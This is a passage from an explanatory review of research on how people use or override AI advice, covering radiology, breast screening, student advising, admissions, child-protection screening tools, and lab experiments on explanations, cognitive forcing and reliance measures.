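According to the editorial, as quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, merging the work of radiologists and AI into one process leads to automation neglect and automation bias. In an interview with Radiology Today, Rajpurkar described case allocation as the most promising arrangement. It also follows most directly from the experiment. The other two arrangements divide up the workflow, which the experiment didn't test. Rajpurkar has a commercial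 interest in the question as a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI.

The opposing view is that assistance can work if hospitals design it well. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review article, points out that people and AI tend to make different mistakes: radiologists miss things because they are tired or distracted, while AI systems fail on unfamiliar images or without context. The review says that dividing the work in a well-structured way may help each side compensate for the other's limits. It also says that a radiologist must keep final authority, for safety and legal liability. That requirement rules out the cases in which the AI decides alone, which is where most of the savings in the CheXpert analysis came from.

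Its best example of successful assistance is a study of prostate cancer in which 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 MRI examinations. With AI assistance, their AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.916. They detected 96.8% of the significant cancers instead of 94.3%, and correctly cleared 50.1% of the patients without one instead of 46.7%. So AI assistance can improve radiologists' performance, even though it didn't with CheXpert. These figures show augmentation, but showing complementarity would require comparing the assisted readers with the AI alone.

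The review also describes a mammography experiment in which trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was incorrect. Experts were just as vulnerable as trainees when the AI wrongly downgraded a suspicious finding.

Another argument for keeping radiologists involved is that reading scans is only part of their job. *AI and Radiology's Evolving Clinical Role* describes a shift toward supervising several AI systems and assessing their outputs, alongside consulting with other doctors. It also predicts that faster imaging will increase demand for scans, as it has before. These are good reasons to think radiologists won't disappear, but supervising AI systems still involves deciding whether to follow or adjust their outputs, and radiologists could easily make the same mistakes there as in the experiment.

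### What breast screening adds

Breast screening can avoid this dispute because in many programmes two radiologists already read each mammogram. A programme can add an AI as another reader and set fixed rules for what happens when the readers disagree, so nobody has to work out how far to move toward the AI's probability.

The review describes a real-world study that added the AI after two radiologists had read the mammograms. If both radiologists decided not to recall a woman but the AI flagged her mammogram, the case went to an arbitrator. Across tens of thousands of examinations, this process found an extra 0.7 to 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women, with very few extra recalls. About 83% of the extra cancers were invasive and 47% were no larger than 10 millimetres. This suggests that many were worth finding early, though the figures don't show whether finding them saved lives.

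This arrangement keeps the AI from influencing the first two judgments, but it adds work. The arbitrator still has to decide whether to follow or override the AI, though only in the few cases where the AI disagrees with both radiologists.

A simulation by Ng and co-authors tested a different rule on more than 280,000 past mammograms from two countries. The AI replaced the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first, and a second radiologist read the rest. Screening performance held up while second human readings fell by as much as 87%. Because the radiologists made their original judgments without this AI, the simulation can't show whether they would become less careful if they knew the AI was checking their work.

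Correlation neglect can also affect a rule like this one. Agreement between the AI and the first radiologist is reassuring only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If both tend to miss the same faint tumours, the rule will close those cases without a second human reading. The simulation suggests that this wasn't a serious problem for the AI and radiologists it covered, but a screening programme that adopts a new AI would need to check again, for example by sending a random sample of the agreed cases to a second radiologist.

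## Student advisers, admissions readers and child-protection screeners

College advisers and child-protection workers routinely have information that the AI lacks, whereas radiologists work largely from the same X-ray as an image classifier. An adviser talks to the student, and a child-protection worker hears an allegation that the risk model never receives. Their overrides therefore have a good chance of improving decisions, but this is hard to check because nobody knows for certain which student needed a warning or which family an agency should have visited.

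### What advisers at Georgia State knew

Georgia State University took part in a randomised trial of an advising programme called MAAPS (Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success). Of 1,037 students who entered in 2016, 520 got specially trained advisers, who used early-warning software, regularly reviewed each student's degree plan and stepped in when they saw a problem. The other 517 had the university's ordinary advisers. After four years, the students in the programme had earned six more credits than the others, and their grade averages were 0.16 points higher. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher.

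The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much of this came from the software and how much from the advisers' judgment. Advisers in the programme also had about 150 students each, half the university's usual number. Only Georgia State, of the eleven universities in the trial, had significant benefits. Across all eleven, with 10,946 students, Arnold Ventures' *Long term follow up of a randomized controlled trial* reports no effect after four years on whether students stayed enrolled or finished their degrees.

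Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for signs that the Georgia State advisers used information the software lacked. After each meeting, advisers had recorded which of 20 types of intervention they made, such as correcting a student's schedule. The researchers tested each type in three steps:

1. Pair students who looked nearly identical when they enrolled, using facts such as school grades and test scores.
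2. Randomly swap the record of who received the intervention within pairs, and repeat this many times.
3. Check whether the real record predicts later results better than the swapped ones do. If so, the intervention carries information about the student's future that the enrolment data don't.

Five types passed. Students whose advisers developed a degree plan with them tended to get higher grades, and those whose advisers recommended a schedule were more likely to stay enrolled. The other three (correcting a schedule, warning about slow progress and asking the student to book an appointment) were associated with lower grades. Advisers would naturally choose students who were already struggling for these, so the lower grades don't show that the advice did harm.

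These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded interventions, or 67%, which is the basis for the estimate that advisers "potentially" used outside information in two thirds of their interventions. The estimate counts every intervention of a type that passed, including routine ones. Advisers recommended a schedule to most students, for example, and students who plan to return are more likely to ask for one, so this type could predict enrolment even if the advice were useless. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records like these cannot establish expert targeting on their own, because different causes can produce identical data.

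The test also sets a low bar for outside information, because it compares advisers only with data from enrolment. A program could also use last term's grades or a missed meeting. Advisers' notes gave 166 reasons for asking students to book an appointment. Of these, 109 were low engagement, usually a missed or unbooked meeting, which a booking system could detect.

The notes are more convincing when they describe individual students. One adviser arranged classes close together for a student who couldn't walk far. Another student felt unprepared for a maths course and wanted to take it in the summer, and the adviser agreed. A third wanted to put off maths just to have a break from it, but the adviser pushed back because the student needed the credits. Conversations like these gave advisers private information. But the researchers had no record of the risk predictions, so they couldn't tell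 when advisers followed or overrode them, or whether overriding helped.

### Two scores for the same applicant

University admissions have no single right answer, because readers choose a class with several aims in mind. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, therefore asked the narrower question of whether getting a higher score for an arbitrary reason raises an applicant's chance of admission.

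Their experiment took place at a highly selective American university in 2022. Readers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10 that ranked the applicant's predicted chance of admission. They also had recommendation letters and reports from school counsellors, which the algorithm didn't use. The score was a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and the university never used it to admit or reject anyone automatically.

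The researchers built two models with the same method and inputs, training one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. The readers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random.

When the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could be zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the arbitrary variation in scores mostly didn't affect readers' decisions. Their data rule out an average effect much above one percentage point. But readers admitted only about 4% of these applicants when they saw the lower score, so even a one-point increase would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter.

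The results are less certain when broken down by how far apart the two scores were. Lee and colleagues describe these effects as inconsistent in direction. But for applicants whom the first model scored higher, the effects they print for each size of gap have the opposite sign from the differences between the admission rates beside them. By those rates, when the scores were at least two points apart, about 4.2% of applicants were admitted if readers saw the higher score and 3.1% if they saw the lower one. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Still, the difference is only a hint, because it comes from dividing up the data after the fact and disappears when the scores are four or more points apart, where it should be strongest.

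Even an effect of zero wouldn't show that readers had corrected anything. They might have given the score real weight but discounted small differences, or ignored it, in which case the tool made no difference to who got in. Applicants with higher scores did get in more often, but that would happen with a model trained on past admissions even if no reader ever looked at its scores.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

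In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" a report of abuse or neglect, which means sending someone to investigate the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. It uses county records to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home or become the subject of another report. The worker also knows what the caller said, which the tool doesn't use. If the score for placement risk is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

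The county later discovered that a fault had given the tool wrong information, often zeros in place of facts that were in the records. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

Workers were good at catching scores that were too low. When they saw a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Cases that should have been labelled mandatory were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high, and did so noticeably only in the top band. They overrode 43% of mistaken mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory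 labels.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still look up the original records, where the facts were correct, and that they had learned the job without a score. A new worker who had always had the tool might do worse.

This is good evidence that people can protect a system against technical faults, but it doesn't show complementarity. A score counts as wrong here only if it differs from the score the tool would have produced without the fault. Workers who corrected every error would therefore only match the working tool, and the county could get the same result by repairing the software.

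Workers who ignored the tool and read the records would also appear to catch its errors. But the county's workers didn't ignore it completely, because the screen-in rate for cases that met the mandatory criteria rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. Their suspicions also seem justified. Among the families they screened in with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for 15% of the others. But nobody investigated the families they screened out, so these figures have the same selective labels problem as those from courts.

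### Overrides and racial gaps

In 2022, Cheng, Stapleton and co-authors reported that the Allegheny workers had made the tool's decisions less racially unequal. The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with it. The table covers cases where workers had a choice.

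| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap was 10.8 points smaller than it would have been if the county had automatically investigated every child whom the tool rated high-risk. But the gap was almost as small before the county started using the tool. The workers prevented the tool from widening the gap, but there is little sign that using it helped them narrow the gap.

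The automatic rule would also have investigated more children, about 59% of the Black and white children in the data, while the workers investigated 47%. Some of the difference in the gap could therefore come from how many children each approach investigates, a problem that also arises when comparing judges with algorithms. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a much stricter rule that investigated only the mandatory cases, about 27% of these children, would still have had a gap of 11.7 points.

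A smaller gap is an improvement if the tool exaggerated the danger to Black children, but not if the workers overlooked real danger. The accuracy figures don't show which happened, because the ranking depends on which data the researchers use. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers with the tool for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the figures are 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that accuracy here means predicting the tool's targets, which isn't what the workers are trying to do, and that the decision to investigate can affect those targets.

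### A trial that followed the children

A randomised trial in Colorado avoids many of these problems by measuring what happened to the children afterwards. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 children reported to one county's child-protection agency between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For randomly chosen households, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The score mostly summarised the family's history with the agency and left out the new allegation.

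Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, from 0.17 per child to about 0.13, although the evidence for this result alone is borderline (p = 0.07). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams didn't investigate more children, so they seem to have chosen better which ones to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children whom the teams decided not to investigate had fewer of these hospital visits afterward.

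Surprisingly, the teams didn't investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Grimon and Mills suggest that having a summary of the family's history let workers focus more on the new allegation. When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". The benefits came mostly in complicated cases. Workers may also have considered which children an investigation would help, rather than which were at the highest risk. Among children with the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little.

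The tool may also have reduced racial inequality here by changing the workers' decisions. Without it, teams were much more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With it, the rates were similar. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

The trial provides strong evidence of augmentation. The evidence for complementarity is weaker, because the county couldn't legally let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how an automatic rule would have performed. They conclude that workers with the tool probably did better than the rule would have. That is plausible, but the algorithm doesn't use the allegation itself, and one that did would be harder to outperform. For example, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history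 and a low score.

The Colorado workers knew what information the score used, but interview studies described in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) found that Allegheny's screeners were often unsure. The paper also reports an online experiment in which 664 people predicted house prices with a model's help. Reminders about information the model lacked made people more likely to combine its prediction with their own judgment, but didn't make them more accurate. In the demand-forecasting experiment, by contrast, knowing the algorithm's inputs did help.

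### A limited budget of overrides

If a worker can override the default only a few times, it matters which cases they choose. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a worker who has a fixed number of overrides for a fixed number of decisions. They argue that many public services already work roughly like this, because places are scarce and managers notice frequent exceptions.

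Their example is housing for homeless people. In each period, two households compete for one place, and the default is to give it to the household in greater need. The worker can see how much each would benefit and can override the default if the other household would benefit more. The gain from overriding is the difference between the two benefits. In about half of all periods, the needier household would also benefit more, so overriding would gain nothing.

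The worker should override if the gain is at least as large as the value of saving the override:

gain now ≥ V(n, k) − V(n, k − 1)

Here n is the number of periods left after this one, k is the number of overrides the worker has now, and V is the total benefit the worker can expect from the remaining periods. With two periods and one override, the right-hand side is the average gain per period, counting periods with nothing to gain as zero.

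Suppose two towns each give a worker one override to use within two days. In both towns, an override gains nothing on half of all days. On the other days, the gain in the first town is 5 or 7, equally often, while the gain in the second is 2 nine times out of ten and 42 one time in ten. The average gain is 3 per day in both towns, so a worker who waits for the second day can expect a gain of 3. In the first town, the worker should use the override on the first day if there is any gain, since even 5 is more than 3. In the second, the worker should pass up a gain of 2 and wait.

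If every gain were a thousand times larger, the threshold would be too, and the worker in each town would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides, under certain assumptions about how benefits are distributed. How often the ideal worker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution, not its scale. Waiting is worthwhile when a few cases offer far larger gains than the others, but less so when most gains are similar.

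An employer could impose a budget like this to discourage weak overrides. Unlike a paperwork requirement that deters good and bad overrides equally, a budget gives people a reason to save their overrides for the best cases, which could improve the override ratio. But the model assumes that workers know exactly how much each override would gain. Judges who are bad at recognising which defendants are risky would make fewer mistakes under a budget only because they could override less often. A budget can also be unfair, because two identical households could get different decisions if one arrives after the worker has run out of overrides.

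The evidence comes from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no algorithm and no official budget. The researchers trained a simple decision tree to predict the usual placement for each household, and counted any other placement as an override.

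Caseworkers' decisions responded to scarcity. When transitional housing had about four more departures (one standard deviation) in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would deny it to a household that would usually get it were 19% lower. The odds of an override of any kind were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, possibly because caseworkers used up their discretion early in the week.

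Neither pattern strongly supports the model. Caseworkers would probably fill empty places even if they had never thought about saving overrides, and Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that difficult cases left over from the weekend could explain the Monday pattern. The study also didn't limit anyone's overrides or measure whether the overrides helped the households, so it can't show that a budget would improve decisions.

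## Explanations, forced reflection and the order in which advice appears

Laboratory experiments can change one feature of AI advice while keeping everything else the same, which courts and child-protection agencies rarely do. Participants get the same task and the same AI, and the experiments vary only whether the advice comes with an explanation, whether something makes people stop and think, and whether people answer before seeing the advice. Researchers hope these changes will lead people to override more of the AI's mistakes without overriding more of its correct answers.

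### Explanations that raised agreement

By 2020, many experiments had found that people decided more accurately when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight of these experiments and found that the AI alone was more accurate than the assisted people in all of them. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often raises their accuracy.

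Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, while unaided people in pilot tests scored 85–87% and 67%. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a one- or two-sentence argument for the LSAT answer.

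On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, higher than the AI alone and higher than unaided participants, who scored 82%. People who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations made no detectable difference to overall accuracy on book reviews or LSAT questions either. But on beer reviews and LSAT questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This didn't happen on book reviews, possibly because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

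The explanations increased agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong, because they presented evidence for whatever answer it gave. If the AI called a negative review positive, the explanation highlighted the review's most positive sentence, and a hurried reader might stop there. Highlights chosen by one of the researchers worked no better than the program's. Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. In a sample of participants' own accounts, 42% of those who had explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to test the AI's reasoning.

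Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was less confident than usual. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. The break-even condition suggests why. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in each set where it was least confident, so to improve on its accuracy there, people had to be more than about 2.6 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. That is difficult because people can know that the AI is unsure without knowing which seven answers are wrong. On the other 25 reviews, the AI was right on 24, so the ratio had to be more than 24.

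### When checking is cheaper than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a reason for results like these. A person who receives advice can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. In earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to do it. On this account, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer much easier than solving the problem.

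Five experiments with 731 people tested this by asking them to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit, which was right 80% of the time, and highlighted a path to it as an explanation. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the error by tracing the path without solving the maze.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path had no detectable effect on over-reliance, although the researchers had expected one in the medium mazes. In the largest mazes (50 squares on each side), it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation at any size, presumably because they are so tedious to follow. When the highlighting turned blue where the path crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.

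People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, someone who checks every answer and fixes every error gains, on average, at most a fifth of the bonus per maze, or 0.2 cents at the low rate and 10 cents at the high one. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the gain at the high rate would be at most half a cent. People can therefore have good reason to check less as an AI improves, even if they don't trust it too much. When a hospital or bank loses far more from an error than its employee does, it will want the employee to check more than the employee has reason to.

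These experiments show that explanations can work, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. A list of the factors behind a credit score can describe the model accurately without showing whether the applicant will repay. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible error, which isn't true of real AI systems.

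### Separating the answer from its explanation

Most experiments show the AI's answer and its explanation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed people's minds. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed them one at a time. Their participants, 27 master's students, worked on visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They first answered alone, then could revise their choice after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced a specialised model.

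The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. So the explanation made them more confident without making them more accurate. However, the sample is small, and the students had already decided twice by the time they read the explanation, which may have left little room for it to change their answers.

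In two larger experiments, students saw everything at once. They answered ten questions, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was right on exactly six. One experiment used the visual puzzles again, with 100 students, and the other used LSAT questions and answers from ChatGPT-5, with 80 students. Each version had 20 students. When the AI is right 60% of the time, the break-even ratio is only 1.5.

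| What students saw with the AI's answer | Right advice spoiled | Wrong advice repaired | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI-written explanation | 16% | 16% | 1.03 | 57% |
| Puzzles: probability of each option | 24% | 38% | 1.55 | 60.5% |
| LSAT: nothing more | 38% | 28% | 0.73 | 48.5% |
| LSAT: probability of each option | 45% | 35% | 0.78 | 47% |
| LSAT: human-written explanation | 32% | 36% | 1.14 | 55.5% |
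| LSAT: AI-written explanation | 11% | 48% | 4.40 | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, unaided students scored only 24.6%, so the AI's answer helped a great deal, but none of the additions was detectably better than the answer alone. On the LSAT questions, the AI-written explanations helped students keep more of the AI's right answers and correct more of its wrong ones, as Bansal and colleagues had hoped explanations would.

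Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems, but that in a visual puzzle the reader has to translate the words back into shapes. That fits the failure of written directions in the mazes. It doesn't explain why the human-written explanations did worse, since they were also text. Those came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where the writer had to argue for every option, including the wrong ones. One untested possibility is that a person defending a wrong answer hides mistakes that might be visible in a model's reasoning.

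The LSAT result is the most encouraging evidence for explanations here, but it comes from only 20 students. The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for error repair, so one is probably a copying mistake. No group answered the LSAT questions unaided, so the experiment can't confirm complementarity. Students who kept the same habits would do worse than an AI that was right more than about 81% of the time, because the required ratio would then exceed 4.4.

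### Making people think before they accept

Another approach tries to make people use the explanation without changing it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people rarely weigh each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. They used an idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick first judgment. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions.

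For each photograph of a meal, the 199 online participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a note when the AI was unsure. Others, in the forcing versions, had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

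The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. The row for meals where the AI was right is calculated from the other two, so it is approximate.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

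Forced reflection clearly reduced over-reliance, recovering almost half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong suggestions. But people also seem to have rejected more right suggestions, and because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this cancelled most of the gain. The ratio of repaired to spoiled advice rose from about 0.3 to 0.8, but people needed a ratio of 3 to beat this AI. On the complete task, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

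People found the forcing versions more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, though chance could explain the difference. The dislike was clearer among people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. Yet they also seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got the complete task right rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% among the others.

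Buçinca and colleagues worry that forced reflection could therefore widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't. The evidence for this is weak. On choosing the ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The paper also tests each group separately, which can't show that one gained more than the other.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a newer review, covers 22 experiments on reliance. It lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the changes that helped. Explanations based on similar examples or influential features mostly had no effect, and the same was true of showing the AI's uncertainty. The review counts the meal experiment as a success for cognitive forcing, although overall accuracy in that experiment hardly changed. It also cites work from 2025 that combines explanations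 with cognitive forcing, including partial explanations by de Jong and co-authors and explanations by Buçinca and co-authors that anticipate what users are likely to misunderstand. The latter are meant to improve people's own skills as well as their use of the advice.

### How often people follow and how well they choose

The meal experiment changed how often people followed the AI much more than it changed their accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues' framework separates these effects by distinguishing the quantity of reliance (the share of recommendations a person follows) from its quality (how well the person tells right recommendations from wrong ones).

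Suppose someone can't tell them apart at all and follows a share A of the recommendations, chosen at random. If the AI's accuracy on a yes-no task is p, that person's expected accuracy is:

Ap + (1 − A)(1 − p)

With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a person who follows half the advice scores 50%. If a new explanation persuades that person to follow 90% of it, the score rises to 66%. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would report a 16-point improvement, but the person is no better at telling when the AI is wrong and would score 70% by always following it.

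Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed two experiments with yes-no decisions. In the first, by Liu and co-authors, people saw static or interactive explanations. In the second, by Schoeffer and other co-authors, people saw no explanation, one that highlighted task-relevant features, or one that highlighted gendered features. Their figures convert easily into the override rates used in the break-even condition.

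| Explanation | Advice followed | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Ratio | Ratio needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: static | 85.9% | 15% | 13% | 0.85 | 2.07 | 61.5% |
| First experiment: interactive | 87.9% | 14% | 8% | 0.59 | 2.07 | 60.7% |
| Second experiment: none | 59.6% | 33% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.33 | 59.5% |
| Second experiment: task-relevant features | 61.0% | 34% | 45% | 1.32 | 1.33 | 56.9% |
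| Second experiment: gendered features | 56.5% | 37% | 52% | 1.39 | 1.33 | 58.0% |

People in the first experiment had ratios below 1, which means they did no better than random choice. In the second, highlighting gendered features made people override the AI more, and highlighting task-relevant features made them override it less, but neither helped them choose better. People who saw gendered highlights were slightly less accurate than those who saw no explanation, even though their follow rate was the closest to the AI's accuracy of 57.1%, which could be mistaken for well-judged trust. The differences in the second experiment are small enough that some of them may be noise.

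Schoeffer and colleagues measure quality with a score from 0 to 1, which shows where a person's accuracy falls between the worst and best possible for their follow rate. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, someone who overrides at random scores 0.5 if they follow half of the advice but only 0.3 if they follow 90% of it. The score can therefore fall just because a person follows more often. Comparing how often people override wrong advice with how often they override correct advice avoids this problem, because the two rates are equal for anyone who chooses at random.

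### Advice before or after a first answer

The order of advice matters because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one considers. An AI answer shown from the start can become the anchor. Bansal and colleagues saw signs of this in participants' descriptions of their methods. Participants more often used the AI's answer as a starting point on the review tasks, where the highlighting was in the text itself. On the LSAT questions, where the advice was in a separate panel, they more often worked out an answer and then used the AI to check it.

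Asking people to answer first removes that anchor but gives them another, their own answer. When the students in the first puzzle experiment disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 82% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 36% of the time at the highest. The link between confidence and refusing to switch remained after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for whether the student and the AI were right, so it can't be fully explained by confident students sensibly keeping correct answers.

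In 2022, Tejeda and co-authors compared the two orders in an experiment where people sorted pictures of everyday things such as animals and vehicles. According to the reanalysis by Schoeffer and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed it less often and were less accurate than people who saw it at once. Yet their follow rate was closer to the AI's accuracy of 59%, which is another example of how comparing follow rate with AI accuracy can mislead.

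By contrast, Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions if they had first decided without assistance. Bansal and colleagues note that even this order didn't achieve complementarity. The meal experiment doesn't show whether answering first is better, because it found no detectable differences between answering first, waiting for the advice and clicking to see it.

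Whether people should answer before or after seeing the AI's advice probably depends on the task. Answering first makes them more likely to keep their own judgment, even when the advice is better. If the AI is far more accurate than the person, it is probably better to show the advice immediately, because rejecting good advice should be the bigger risk. Asking for the person's answer first makes more sense if they often have information the AI lacks. It also takes longer, since the person has to do the whole task before the AI can help.

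### What reliance measures capture and miss

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. People answered before seeing the AI's advice in 20 of them and saw the advice from the start in only four (some experiments used both designs). But Buçinca and colleagues treated answering first as a way to reduce over-reliance. If it does reduce over-reliance, most of these experiments may understate how much people over-rely on AI in workplaces where the advice appears immediately.

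The simplest measures are the share of recommendations people follow and the share of first answers they change. Neither reflects whether the advice was right. Over-reliance and under-reliance rates do, but they don't separate the AI's influence from coincidence. Someone who makes the same mistake as the AI counts as over-relying on it, even if they would have given the same answer without it.

Two newer measures cover only cases where the person and the AI disagree. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's right answer after first answering wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own right answer when the AI is wrong. These rates are a and 1 − b in the condition by Fügener and colleagues. They describe the person well, but finding out whether the person and the AI together beat the AI alone also requires a count of each kind of disagreement.

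Suppose both measures are 80%, and that in 100 cases the AI is right and the person wrong in 20, while the person is right and the AI wrong in 10. The person overrides 4 of the AI's correct answers and corrects 8 of its errors, so the pair gets four more cases right than the AI would by itself. If the counts are 30 and 5 instead, and both measures are still 80%, the person overrides 6 correct answers and corrects 4 errors, so the pair gets two fewer right than the AI would.

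Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Researchers variously use "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance" to describe a person switching from a wrong initial answer to the AI's right one. In many experiments, researchers also ask people how much they trust the AI, but people can report high trust in a system and still follow it at the wrong times.

The experiments are narrow. Twenty of the 22 used novices, seven used a simulated AI, and most measured single decisions rather than how reliance changes with experience. Almost all used tasks with a fixed right answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that text from generative AI often has no single right answer and that people can accept part of it and change the rest, so measures designed for accepting or rejecting a label don't easily apply to it.

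## Algorithms that advise on only some cases

A designer can choose which cases come with advice, or have the algorithm recommend something other than its best decision. Explanations, forced reflection and the order of advice, by contrast, all leave the recommendation unchanged.

### A hiring game with five rules

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested both ideas in an online game. The 1,083 participants each made hiring decisions on 25 imaginary applicants. Whether an applicant was good depended on the role they applied for, which only the participant knew, and a personality type from A to E, which only the algorithm had. Participants could see a chart of the whole applicant pool and an explanation of their algorithm's rule. They earned a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was right.

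The reported figures fit a pool in which each personality type had two applicants for Engineering (always good), two for Sales and one for Communications. Using only the department, a participant could get 19 of the 25 right (76%) by hiring everyone except Communications applicants. Using only personality type, the algorithm could get the same score by hiring everyone except type A.

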